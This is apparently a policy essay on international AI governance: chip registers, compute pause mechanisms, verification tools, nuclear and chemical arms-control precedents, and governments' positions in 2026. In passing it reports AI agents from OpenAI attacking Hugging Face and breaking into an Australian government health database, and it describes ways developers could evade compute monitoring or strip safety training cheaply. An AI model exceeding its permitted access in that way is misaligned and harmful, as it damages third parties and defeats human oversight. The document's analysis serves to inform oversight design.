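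Lowering the registration threshold would help. If the register included every site with 1,000 or more chips, the threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest, an operator would need more than 100 sites to finish in the same time. Splitting a run also slows it down, because the sites have to exchange data over long distances. If that halved utilisation to 20%, the run would take 58 days. But it would be better to register chips by owner as well as by site, so that a company with 100,000 chips appears on the register wherever it keeps them. Inspectors would then have to look for front companies, as tax authorities and banks do.

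### An agency with a chip agreement behind it

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that governments would build in five phases. National institutes would test frontier models, then share methods and results through their network. Governments would then agree on common safeguards at AI summits. Next, the agency would check whether companies keep their commitments, at first by reading published documents and later by remote monitoring. Inspectors would try out visits to data centres only in the last phase. The agency would examine companies and facilities itself, unlike an organisation that certifies states.

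The first two phases have largely happened, but the third has not. Governments promised in Seoul in 2024 to work on thresholds for severe risk and still have no common ones. Belfield expected the whole process to take years or decades. He points out that the IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding.

The agency would have little hold over a state that refused to take part, so Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement. It copies a rule in the NPT that restricts exports of nuclear material to states without IAEA inspections. Under the agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state unless the agency had found it compliant. This too would come in stages:

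1. Chip makers and large buyers give every advanced chip an identity number and report each transfer to a register. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips it has received, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips, including a way to verify location.
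4. Members withhold chips from states outside the inspection system.

The location check relies on the speed of light. A verifier sends the chip a coded message and times the round trip. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a poor connection can also cause a delay.

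Belfield's threat is credible because a developer has to replace its chips every few years to stay at the frontier, whereas a state that has bought uranium can keep it for decades. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of the most advanced kind, so the controls would not affect ordinary electronics.

Smuggling is a bigger problem than Belfield thought in 2024, when he called diversion "relatively small and insignificant". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, half the number at one of the small sites in the calculation above. A register would have helped investigators find out who last held them.

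The agreement also has the least power over the United States, the country that matters most. Exporters can deny chips to the United Arab Emirates, but Nvidia designs its chips in the United States. Taiwan, which manufactures the chips, and the Netherlands, which supplies essential machines, could in theory cut off American companies, but both rely on the United States for their defence. Belfield expected the agency to begin with American allies and leave China out. The two countries with the most AI computing power would then be the hardest for the agency to discipline.

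### A pause button in the chips

Belfield wants frontier training to continue under supervision, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to stop it. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" would block any training run above an agreed amount of compute, using technical limits in the hardware, tracking of chips and their users, and laws on production and export. One co-author belongs to PauseAI.

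Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system with income tax. Lawmakers first set the rates, just as they would set limits on compute. Employers withhold tax before paying wages, just as a chip could block a forbidden run before it starts. Tax inspectors later audit the accounts, as inspectors would audit chip sales and usage logs. They argue that a pause needs all of these parts, because people will find secret ways round the controls if there are no audits, and auditors need clear limits to measure against.

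The hardware would need several limits at once. In the 29-day run calculated above, each of the 100,000 chips performs 10^21 operations. A manufacturer could cap each chip at that number, but a developer with a million chips would reach the same total of 10^26 after only 10^20 operations per chip, so the system would also have to limit how many chips can work together. A fixed cap would also hurt harmless users, because a hospital running the same chip at the same speed would reach it within a month. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore include licences that an authority can renew.

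A government that accepted such chips would have to trust whoever issued the licences, because an issuer able to stop a dangerous training run could also shut down a rival's economy. Shared control would reduce this danger, such as by having the chips require approval from authorities in several countries before a licence changed.

Article IV of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let an international agency monitor declared training runs and demand checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. If the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency could order a pause, and states could appeal against excessive delays. The order would work only if the developer had declared the run and obeyed, though it would not require special chips. The agency would also hold copies of the world's most valuable models, which would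 make it a target for intelligence services.

### Which checks work now

Many proposals rely on hardware that nobody has built. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table covers those most relevant to inspection.

| Check | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Works now | Misses companies that own their chips, and does not combine records from different providers |
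| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Works now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against operators who disguise their work |
| Power meters and heat images | Work now for finding large sites | Cannot tell AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing |
| Identity checks on customers who rent compute | Near-term | A customer can spread the work over several providers |
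| Counters in the chip that measure operations securely | Need research and development | No working prototype at the needed standard |
| Cryptographic proof of what a company trained | Among the least mature | Not ready for treaty verification |
| Limits that the chip enforces itself | Among the least mature | Not ready for treaty verification |

The recognition software identified training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model, but that would still produce many false alarms. If 1,000 large computing jobs included ten undeclared training runs, and the software were wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it would flag about 59 jobs, only nine or ten of them correctly. Inspectors could use the results to decide where to look, but could not accuse a state on that evidence.

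Power monitoring is good at finding the site with 100,000 chips, which would draw well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. Each of the ten smaller sites would use about a tenth of that and could be mistaken for an ordinary data centre.

Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but engineers built the counters for debugging, and operators can access them through the chip's software. According to an estimate Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms had started in April 2026, inspectors could rely on it between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get the counters into every chip.

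*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, is more optimistic. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware, even on pessimistic assumptions. Other agreements would need major investment in monitoring equipment. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because inspectors can already check whether a large data centre exists and roughly how much of its capacity is in use. The tools for proving what it computed without seeing the developer's secrets do not yet meet the standard a treaty requires.

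Ansari also argues that inspectors need hardware that shows tampering, much as the IAEA's seals do, because a determined state can eventually break into any device. A state has to explain a broken seal, even though the break does not prove that it has built a bomb.

### What compute counts miss

Developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate it falls tenfold in 27 months, and one site with 10,000 chips could then do in 29 days what had previously taken 100,000 chips the same time. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models. This is sensible, but the experts would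 act only after somebody had trained such a model. A falling threshold would also bring in more and smaller companies each year, until the agency could no longer inspect them all.

Compute thresholds also give inspectors little information about what people do with a model after training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents, which no power meter would detect. Nuclear inspectors can detect theft more easily, because stolen plutonium is missing from the stockpile, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

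A developer's own use of its compute is the hardest for inspectors to see. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, most of them ran on an unreleased model. An inspector counting OpenAI's chips that week would have found nothing wrong. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log all their compute by purpose, including what their own staff and agents use, and open the logs to auditors. Governments could then limit the share used to make models more capable. In one example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and more than half of the compute then serves customers.

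Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a basic version of their scheme would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong motive to cheat. They think stronger audits could reduce the error to about 6%. That is still a lot of compute at the frontier, since 6% of a million chips is 60,000, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks.

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that the companies can report and independent auditors can verify. Such rules could cover things that counting chips would not reveal, such as who approved a model for internal use and what its agents could reach. If OpenAI had been required to log an approval for every agent with internet access, auditors could have looked for missing approvals before the attack.

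Such audits depend on the company keeping honest records. Chip counts are harder to fake, because inspectors can compare them with the manufacturer's sales records. An agency would do best to use the count to work out how much compute a company has, then require the company to account for all of it. Inspectors would have a reason to ask for more information if the company could not explain some of the chip hours.

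### Detection and enforcement in Iran, Syria and Russia

The IAEA can detect a violation but has no power to end it. Wasil (2024) examines the case of Iran in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*. In 2002, opponents of the Iranian government revealed its secret nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors investigated, and the Board of Governors reported Iran to the Security Council in early 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the revelation. An AI developer could complete dozens of 29-day training runs in that time.

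Sanctions helped bring about the nuclear deal of 2015, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections. The negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb if it broke the deal, so that other governments would have time to respond. Analysts call this period the breakout time. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran later exceeded them. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing the next day. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, so the attack also reduced what outsiders knew about the programme.

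Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, points out that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. People did disagree over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors cannot measure as they measure uranium. He expects a similar "last mile" problem in AI. An agency might track the ten largest data centres but fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed down automated research. He thinks some breakout times in AI could be hours or even seconds.

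The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) formally has stronger inspection powers. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at 12 hours' notice, but none ever has, partly because the accused state might demand one in return. A power that depends on one government accusing another may go unused, so an AI agency should be able to order short-notice visits itself.

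Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up the stockpile it had declared. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, but Russia protected its ally from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil notes that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation of Russia when he wrote. Russia could also have vetoed any Security Council penalty, as the United States and China could in a dispute over AI.

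The OPCW has begun to study AI because models can make toxic chemicals easier to design, and it published a report on the subject in March 2026. But it cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its test results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes but AI Companies Are Not Answering*. Its inspectors can enter a chemical plant because the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the plant's government to let them in. An AI agency would need governments to accept a similar obligation.

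Defenders of inspection reply that these cases are the failures, and that successes attract less notice. By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles its members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. It is hard to tell how much the inspectors contributed, because alliances and the fear of retaliation also discouraged states from building weapons. Wasil values inspectors mainly for providing facts that other governments trust. He also thinks an AI agreement could succeed without being permanent if it gave researchers enough time to learn how to control advanced systems.

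Brundage, too, supports an AI agency, which he considers necessary for some purposes but not enough to prevent a crisis. He suggests that trusted AI systems could help inspectors monitor the last mile. Such systems would work fast enough, but the best ones would come from the companies under inspection, and the inspectors would first have to verify that they were reliable.

### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

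*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They also point out that software is harder to detect than a reactor, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about the dangers. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but argues that the comparison can still be useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

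She describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States offered to hand nuclear technology to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT succeeded two decades later, when both superpowers had large arsenals and an interest in keeping other countries from building their own. By this reasoning, China would see a chip agreement that initially excluded it the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

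Belfield answers several common objections. Training a frontier model requires enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity, even though the finished product is software. Some steps in making advanced chips have only one to three suppliers in the world, fewer than any of the nuclear goods under export control. Where people disagree about the dangers, he expects tests of the models to supply evidence. The tests have begun to do this for hacking, but not yet for loss of control.

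His reply on hardware is convincing for large training runs but weak for everything that happens afterwards. Two other differences from nuclear inspections would remain even with a chip register. First, the NPT exempts the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 from compulsory inspections. These include the United States and China, where an AI agency would have to start. Second, as If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out, the NPT contains a weapon that already exists, while a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from building it even once. There are nine nuclear-armed states, and an agency enforcing such a ban could not count that many exceptions as a success.

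Some opponents reject the whole idea. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. If they are right about that potential, a state that kept its promises while a rival cheated could lose far more than money. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* also starts from the danger of unchecked promises, but concludes that governments should build the means of checking them and that Australia could help. The evidence so far favours building these tools, because a government can develop and test them at home before deciding whether to sign any agreement.

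Negotiators could also limit the first agreement to what they can already detect. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would allow at most three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. An AI agreement could likewise begin with data centres of 100,000 chips or more. However, the superpowers kept testing weapons underground for almost three decades, and developers would have a similar incentive to move their work to smaller sites.

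## Which governments would give an international body authority

An international body has only the powers that states give it, either by treaty or by a vote in an organisation they already belong to. Its inspectors, for example, can enter a data centre only if the host country has agreed to let them in. Between September and November 2026, most of the governments that matter for frontier AI said publicly how much authority they were willing to give.

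### The Call for Control and Guterres's deadline

Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. The website of the President of the Republic of Finland listed 20 countries as supporters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number at 21 a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. Other leaders can still sign.

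The signatories made three requests, one each to companies, governments and UN member states. The first, mandatory testing before release, needs a law in each country where developers work, because a company can't make testing mandatory for itself. They asked governments for common standards, shared incident reports, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. They asked UN member states to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states.

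"Enable verification" could mean inspectors with a right to enter data centres, or only a laboratory that develops methods for states to use. The signatories did not mention licences or penalties, and none promised to accept inspections. The vague wording probably helped Denmark, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates to agree, but the hardest part still has to be negotiated.

In November, Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. The next day he told the Security Council that states also needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, Xinhua reported. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

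A year is a short time to set up an international body with real powers. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect in July 1957. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and its inspectorate opened in 1997. States could probably agree within a year on a definition of an AI incident and a list of common tests, but a right to inspect would take longer because parliaments would have to ratify it.

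### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting of ministers on frontier AI, chaired by its foreign minister. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Because the Council deals with threats to peace, France justified raising the subject there by arguing that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

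Four guests from outside government spoke. The table draws on reports by Xinhua and Reuters (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

| Speaker | Main concern | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN Panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control | A common definition of AI incidents and shared reporting; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
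| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Keeping advanced AI under meaningful human control | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast reporting and classification of incidents; secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to share threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse, such as for biological weapons, and loss of control if progress accelerates | Narrow agreements that every country can support; ways for states to assess frontier models and verify promises; common tests and notification of serious incidents |
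| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else | Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did; standards for disclosing incidents; more open-source AI |

Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He also said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He did not propose an international body that could reject the evidence, so under his plan companies might still decide for themselves whether it is strong enough.

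Amodei's request for verification goes further, because states would need access to a developer's models to assess them. His example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any method, so a new ban would add little unless it also placed duties on developers. Delangue's proposal on records is the easiest to turn into law. It would also have helped his company, which had to reconstruct the July attack from its own systems before OpenAI came forward. He warned the Council against science-fiction imagery and said fear should not drive decisions about the technology.

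The governments disagreed more than the guests did. 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that the French minister wanted common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism. Britain's foreign secretary said people would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation in place. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, replied that fast progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control AI, and any international dialogue to be between governments and proceed by consensus, which would let Russia block any decision.

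### Why the United States refuses

In the General Assembly a day earlier, President Trump had rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the United States would watch AI through its Department of Justice and keep its lead safely and responsibly. Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

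The administration offers other countries a different kind of cooperation. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a declaration that describes AI mainly as an opportunity for growth. He urged free-market economies to work together on "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). A country would gain this ability by attracting researchers and investment, without having to build every part of the technology at home. The offer is attractive to a country with capital and engineers, but does little to help a government find out whether an American model is safe for its hospitals.

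The refusal has a serious argument behind it. Most of the world's AI computing power is American, so if a majority of states could limit training, most of them would be voting on another country's industry and would lose little themselves. The other states object in turn that most of them would share the damage from a dangerous model without having any say over it, as Australia did when an agent got into its health database.

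*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump even with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Trump's language sets him apart, but his unwillingness to give up control is less unusual. France, Japan and India had not signed the Call either, and Russia wanted decisions to stay at the national level. The administration has also made one exception to its own rule, a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, described by the Center on International Cooperation. Such a deal lets Washington exchange promises with its main rival without giving anyone else a vote.

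### China's support for the UN, and its own organisation

China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing technology. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that states should improve their rules, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. In November he warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, as Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports.

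These principles would rule out some of the strongest proposals for enforcement. Withholding advanced chips from states that refuse inspection would be a technological barrier, and a coalition that began with American allies would be an exclusive circle. Fu also opposes using a technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs, and a government could raise that objection to almost any inspection it didn't want. China has given up little by supporting the UN so far, because the UN has not asked for access to a Chinese data centre and China can veto any Security Council resolution that would require such access.

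China has created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of that month. By November China's legislature had ratified the agreement and the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post on a ministry briefing.

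*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026) lists wider access to AI, more cooperation, and safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives. None of these objectives would let WAICO's staff test a model or demand a company's records. The ministry said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and training in developing countries. WAICO's oversight functions are therefore close to the weakest end of the scale, although its members could add powers later.

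Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan for WAICO with 14 other AI institutions and agreements shortly before the signing. They scored how strongly the founding texts emphasise various principles and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

On the index, WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN's Dialogue and Panel 0. Guey and colleagues concluded that no existing organisation both admitted any state without a test of political values and put development first. The index is less useful for judging oversight, because it treats safety as the opposite of development. Many governments want both, but a body that gave full weight to both would score lower than one that focused only on development.

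They consider three possible futures for WAICO: a competitor to Western-led groups, a complement to the UN, or a place where developing countries agree on a common position before negotiating elsewhere. They think the third is most likely and call it "a caucus with an address". They also predicted little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which was founded mostly by advanced economies. WAICO's membership since then mostly fits that prediction, though the known exceptions include Brazil and Serbia. Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the Call for Control, so its government evidently sees no conflict between them.

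### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain did not sign the Call in September. That week its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, Stanciuc reports. The G20, which consists of the largest economies, the European Union and the African Union, is a good place to bargain because it includes all six major absentees from the Call.

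The G20 is poorly suited to running anything, because it has no permanent staff, decides by consensus and cannot bind its members. But in April 2009, during the financial crisis, its leaders created a lasting body without a treaty, the Financial Stability Board, to watch for risks in the world's banks and markets. The Board still depends on national regulators to carry out its recommendations. Britain could aim for a similar board for AI, with the testing institutes as its technical staff. Burnham would need Trump's consent even for that, and Trump might give it more readily to a board of national officials than to a UN agency.

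### What lower-income countries want

Most governments have no frontier developer to protect. They worry about access to the technology and having a voice in decisions. Guterres told the Security Council in November that most states, including many developing countries, have had little say in the AI that will shape their futures.

The summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that month was officially about AI safety, but its final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have a basic amount of computing power. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also said participants had urged support for an international effort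 to keep frontier models under human control. These governments want the same agreement to cover both safety and access to AI.

The NPT has a similar bargain. States that gave up nuclear weapons gained a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it, though developing countries have often complained that they got too little help. An AI body could offer test results in local languages, early warning of software flaws and time on shared computers. Together these might be worth more to Kenya than a seat on a committee, and none of them requires giving anyone a dangerous model.

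WAICO has already made an offer of this kind. Addamah's *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (2026) reports that Ethiopia's technology ministry presented its founding membership as a way to strengthen partnerships and show its commitment to AI. If Western governments propose only inspections and restrictions, many countries will find WAICO's terms more attractive. Some richer countries share the concern about dependence. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Macron told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and models, and that countries must be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors".

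### Objections to handing over authority

One objection to giving an international agency authority over AI is that voters cannot remove its head, as they can a government that regulates AI badly. The objection is strongest against an agency that licenses individual models, since its decisions could put people out of work or deny them a useful medicine. It is weaker against one that only tests models and publishes the results, because national governments would still decide what to do and have to defend the decision to their voters.

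A body that can stop training everywhere would also attract anyone who wanted to misuse it. Bengio named concentration of power as one of the three great threats from AI, and a world regulator would concentrate power too. American officials fear that authoritarian governments would gain influence over such a body, while Chinese officials fear that the United States and its allies would use it to hold China back. Both fears are reasonable, which is a reason to divide the work. One group of states could write the rules, technical staff could apply them, and independent judges could hear appeals.

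Governments may also fear that they could never take the authority back. Treaties usually address this by letting states leave. The NPT lets a state withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea used that clause in 2003. For AI, three months would be enough to complete a very large training run, so a right to leave would also help cheaters escape oversight. States could instead grant powers for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and vote on whether to renew them. An expiry date would reassure a reluctant parliament without letting one government withdraw during an investigation.

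### Universal membership or a smaller coalition

Universal bodies have the better claim to speak for everyone who might be harmed, but if they require consensus, they can act only when their most reluctant member agrees. Suppose each state is 95% likely to accept a proposal and decides independently. Twenty states would all accept it about 36% of the time (0.95^20), but all 193 UN members would do so only about once in 20,000 times. Real governments trade favours and follow their allies, so the true odds are much better, but large groups still tend to reach consensus by weakening the text.

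A coalition can agree on more than a universal body but covers less. By the UN Panel's figures for large AI clusters, a body that included every other country could cover at most 25% of the computing power without the United States, 85% without China, and 10% without either. By this measure, American membership matters five times as much as Chinese membership. However, the United States would be unlikely to accept limits that did not bind its main competitor, so in practice an agreement to restrict training needs both countries.

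### What a body could do without them

Several international regimes began without a major power, with mixed results.

| Regime | Major powers outside at the start | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, in force from 1970 | France and China, which both had nuclear weapons | Most other states gave up the right to build such weapons; France and China joined in 1992 |
| Mine Ban Treaty, in force from 1999 | United States, Russia and China | Members destroyed more than 50 million stored landmines; five European members later left because of the threat from Russia |
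| Kyoto Protocol on climate change, in force from 2005 | United States; China joined but had no target | All 36 countries that took full part met their first targets, some by buying credits, while world emissions kept rising |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the most encouraging precedent for a treaty that starts without some major powers, because it was useful for 22 years before the last two recognised nuclear powers joined. But its main purpose was to restrain states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and those states joined early. An AI treaty without the United States would leave out the country whose companies most need restraining. It would be more like the Kyoto Protocol, whose members kept their promises while emissions grew elsewhere.

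The landmine treaty shows that a coalition can lose members over time. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the Call for Control, left the treaty in late 2025 and early 2026 because they had concluded that they could no longer do without a weapon that Russia kept. A state that had promised to limit its AI might also withdraw if a hostile neighbour did not limit its own.

A coalition's best source of influence is access to its market. Developers want to sell in Germany, Canada and Singapore, and those governments could all refuse to admit a model that had not passed a common test. Outside powers may retaliate, though. In 2012 the EU began to charge airlines for emissions on all flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to comply, and the US Congress moved to shield American ones. Before the year ended, the EU suspended the charge on flights to other continents. In 2016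 the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization agreed on a milder global scheme. European pressure may have helped produce that scheme, but it was not enough to impose Europe's own rules.

A body without the two largest powers could still do useful work that needs no permission from them:

- test every open model and every model on sale in its members' markets;
- collect incident reports from victims, as well as from developers with offices in member states;
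- inspect data centres on members' territory, including those that foreign companies use. OpenAI and its partners announced a very large one in the United Arab Emirates, a signatory of the Call, in May 2025.

A coalition without the United States and China could not inspect unreleased models in American or Chinese laboratories, or slow a race between the two countries. It should therefore begin with tests and incident reports, and write its rules so that a later American or Chinese government could join without restarting the negotiations.

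### A new agency or an existing one

The Call's signatories asked states to build on existing mechanisms as well as to explore a new institution. An existing body has staff and members. The General Assembly created the UN Panel by a simple vote, and could vote the same way to give it a testing budget or ask it to issue formal alerts. But the Assembly cannot oblige a company or government to hand over a model. The network of testing institutes has the technical skill, and the United States already belongs to it, but the network has no treaty and China is not a member.

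Governments could give a new agency exactly the powers it needs, but only through a new negotiation in which any of them could reopen any question. WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year because its founders did not try to agree on how inspections would work. States could follow the order in which the EU built its own system, starting with shared tests and reporting through existing bodies and adding legal powers later. The danger is that they stop after the first stage, as governments often do when a temporary arrangement is comfortable.

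### Votes and vetoes

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The United States and China can therefore block any measure they dislike, and this is probably the only arrangement either would accept for sanctions. A veto over technical matters would do far more damage, because nobody would trust test results if a government could block a finding that its own company's model had failed.

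The aviation and ozone treaties give international bodies an intermediate level of authority. ICAO's council can adopt a safety standard by a two-thirds majority, and a state that cannot follow it may keep its own rules but must tell the others how they differ. The ozone treaty is stricter. If members cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of them can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, as long as that majority includes most developing countries and most developed ones. The new limits bind all members.

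An AI agreement could use a double majority in a similar way. A stricter testing standard might need the support of most members, including members that together hold most of the world's AI computing power. The first condition would give lower-income countries a real voice. While the United States holds 75% of that computing power, the second would let it veto regulation of its industry. This power would shrink if other countries caught up, whereas a permanent seat on the Security Council does not depend on the holder's current strength.

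### One institution or several rivals

Several institutions already compete. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, the United States is gathering free-market partners, the Call's signatories want something new at the UN, and France sponsored a separate declaration in Paris in November. Competition may even help capacity building, since Ethiopia, for example, can accept computers from one group and training from another.

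Rivalry between the bodies does harm when they judge the same model. A developer that failed a test in Europe could point to a pass from a friendlier institute, and governments would choose whichever result suited them. Guterres has tried to keep the groups connected. He attended the signing in Shanghai and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. A single agency isn't achievable for now, but rival bodies could agree on what counts as an incident and accept each other's test records. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both camps, could propose this. The United States and China, which already have a deal on incidents, could adopt the same definition without joining either.

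## What makes developers cooperate

Until governments agree on an institution with legal powers, an outside panel or testing institute can influence developers by publishing what it knows, or by passing it to someone the company depends on, such as a regulator, supplier, large customer, court or insurer. All of these have changed companies' conduct at some point, though rarely on the most dangerous risks.

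### Publicity and the Seoul promises

Publicity works when a company fears losing customers, staff or investors. Google launched its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests, although it had promised in Seoul the year before to be more open. Researchers and journalists complained, and about three weeks later Google published a short report. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its promise. Google published a safety report with Gemini 3 when it launched the model that November. The criticism probably made Google publish sooner, but outsiders cannot tell whether it improved the tests.

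Critics outside government also need to know what a company has agreed to, because they can't criticise it for ignoring terms that only it and the government have read. In September 2026, a group of advocates asked President Trump to release the confidential federal framework for reviewing new models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

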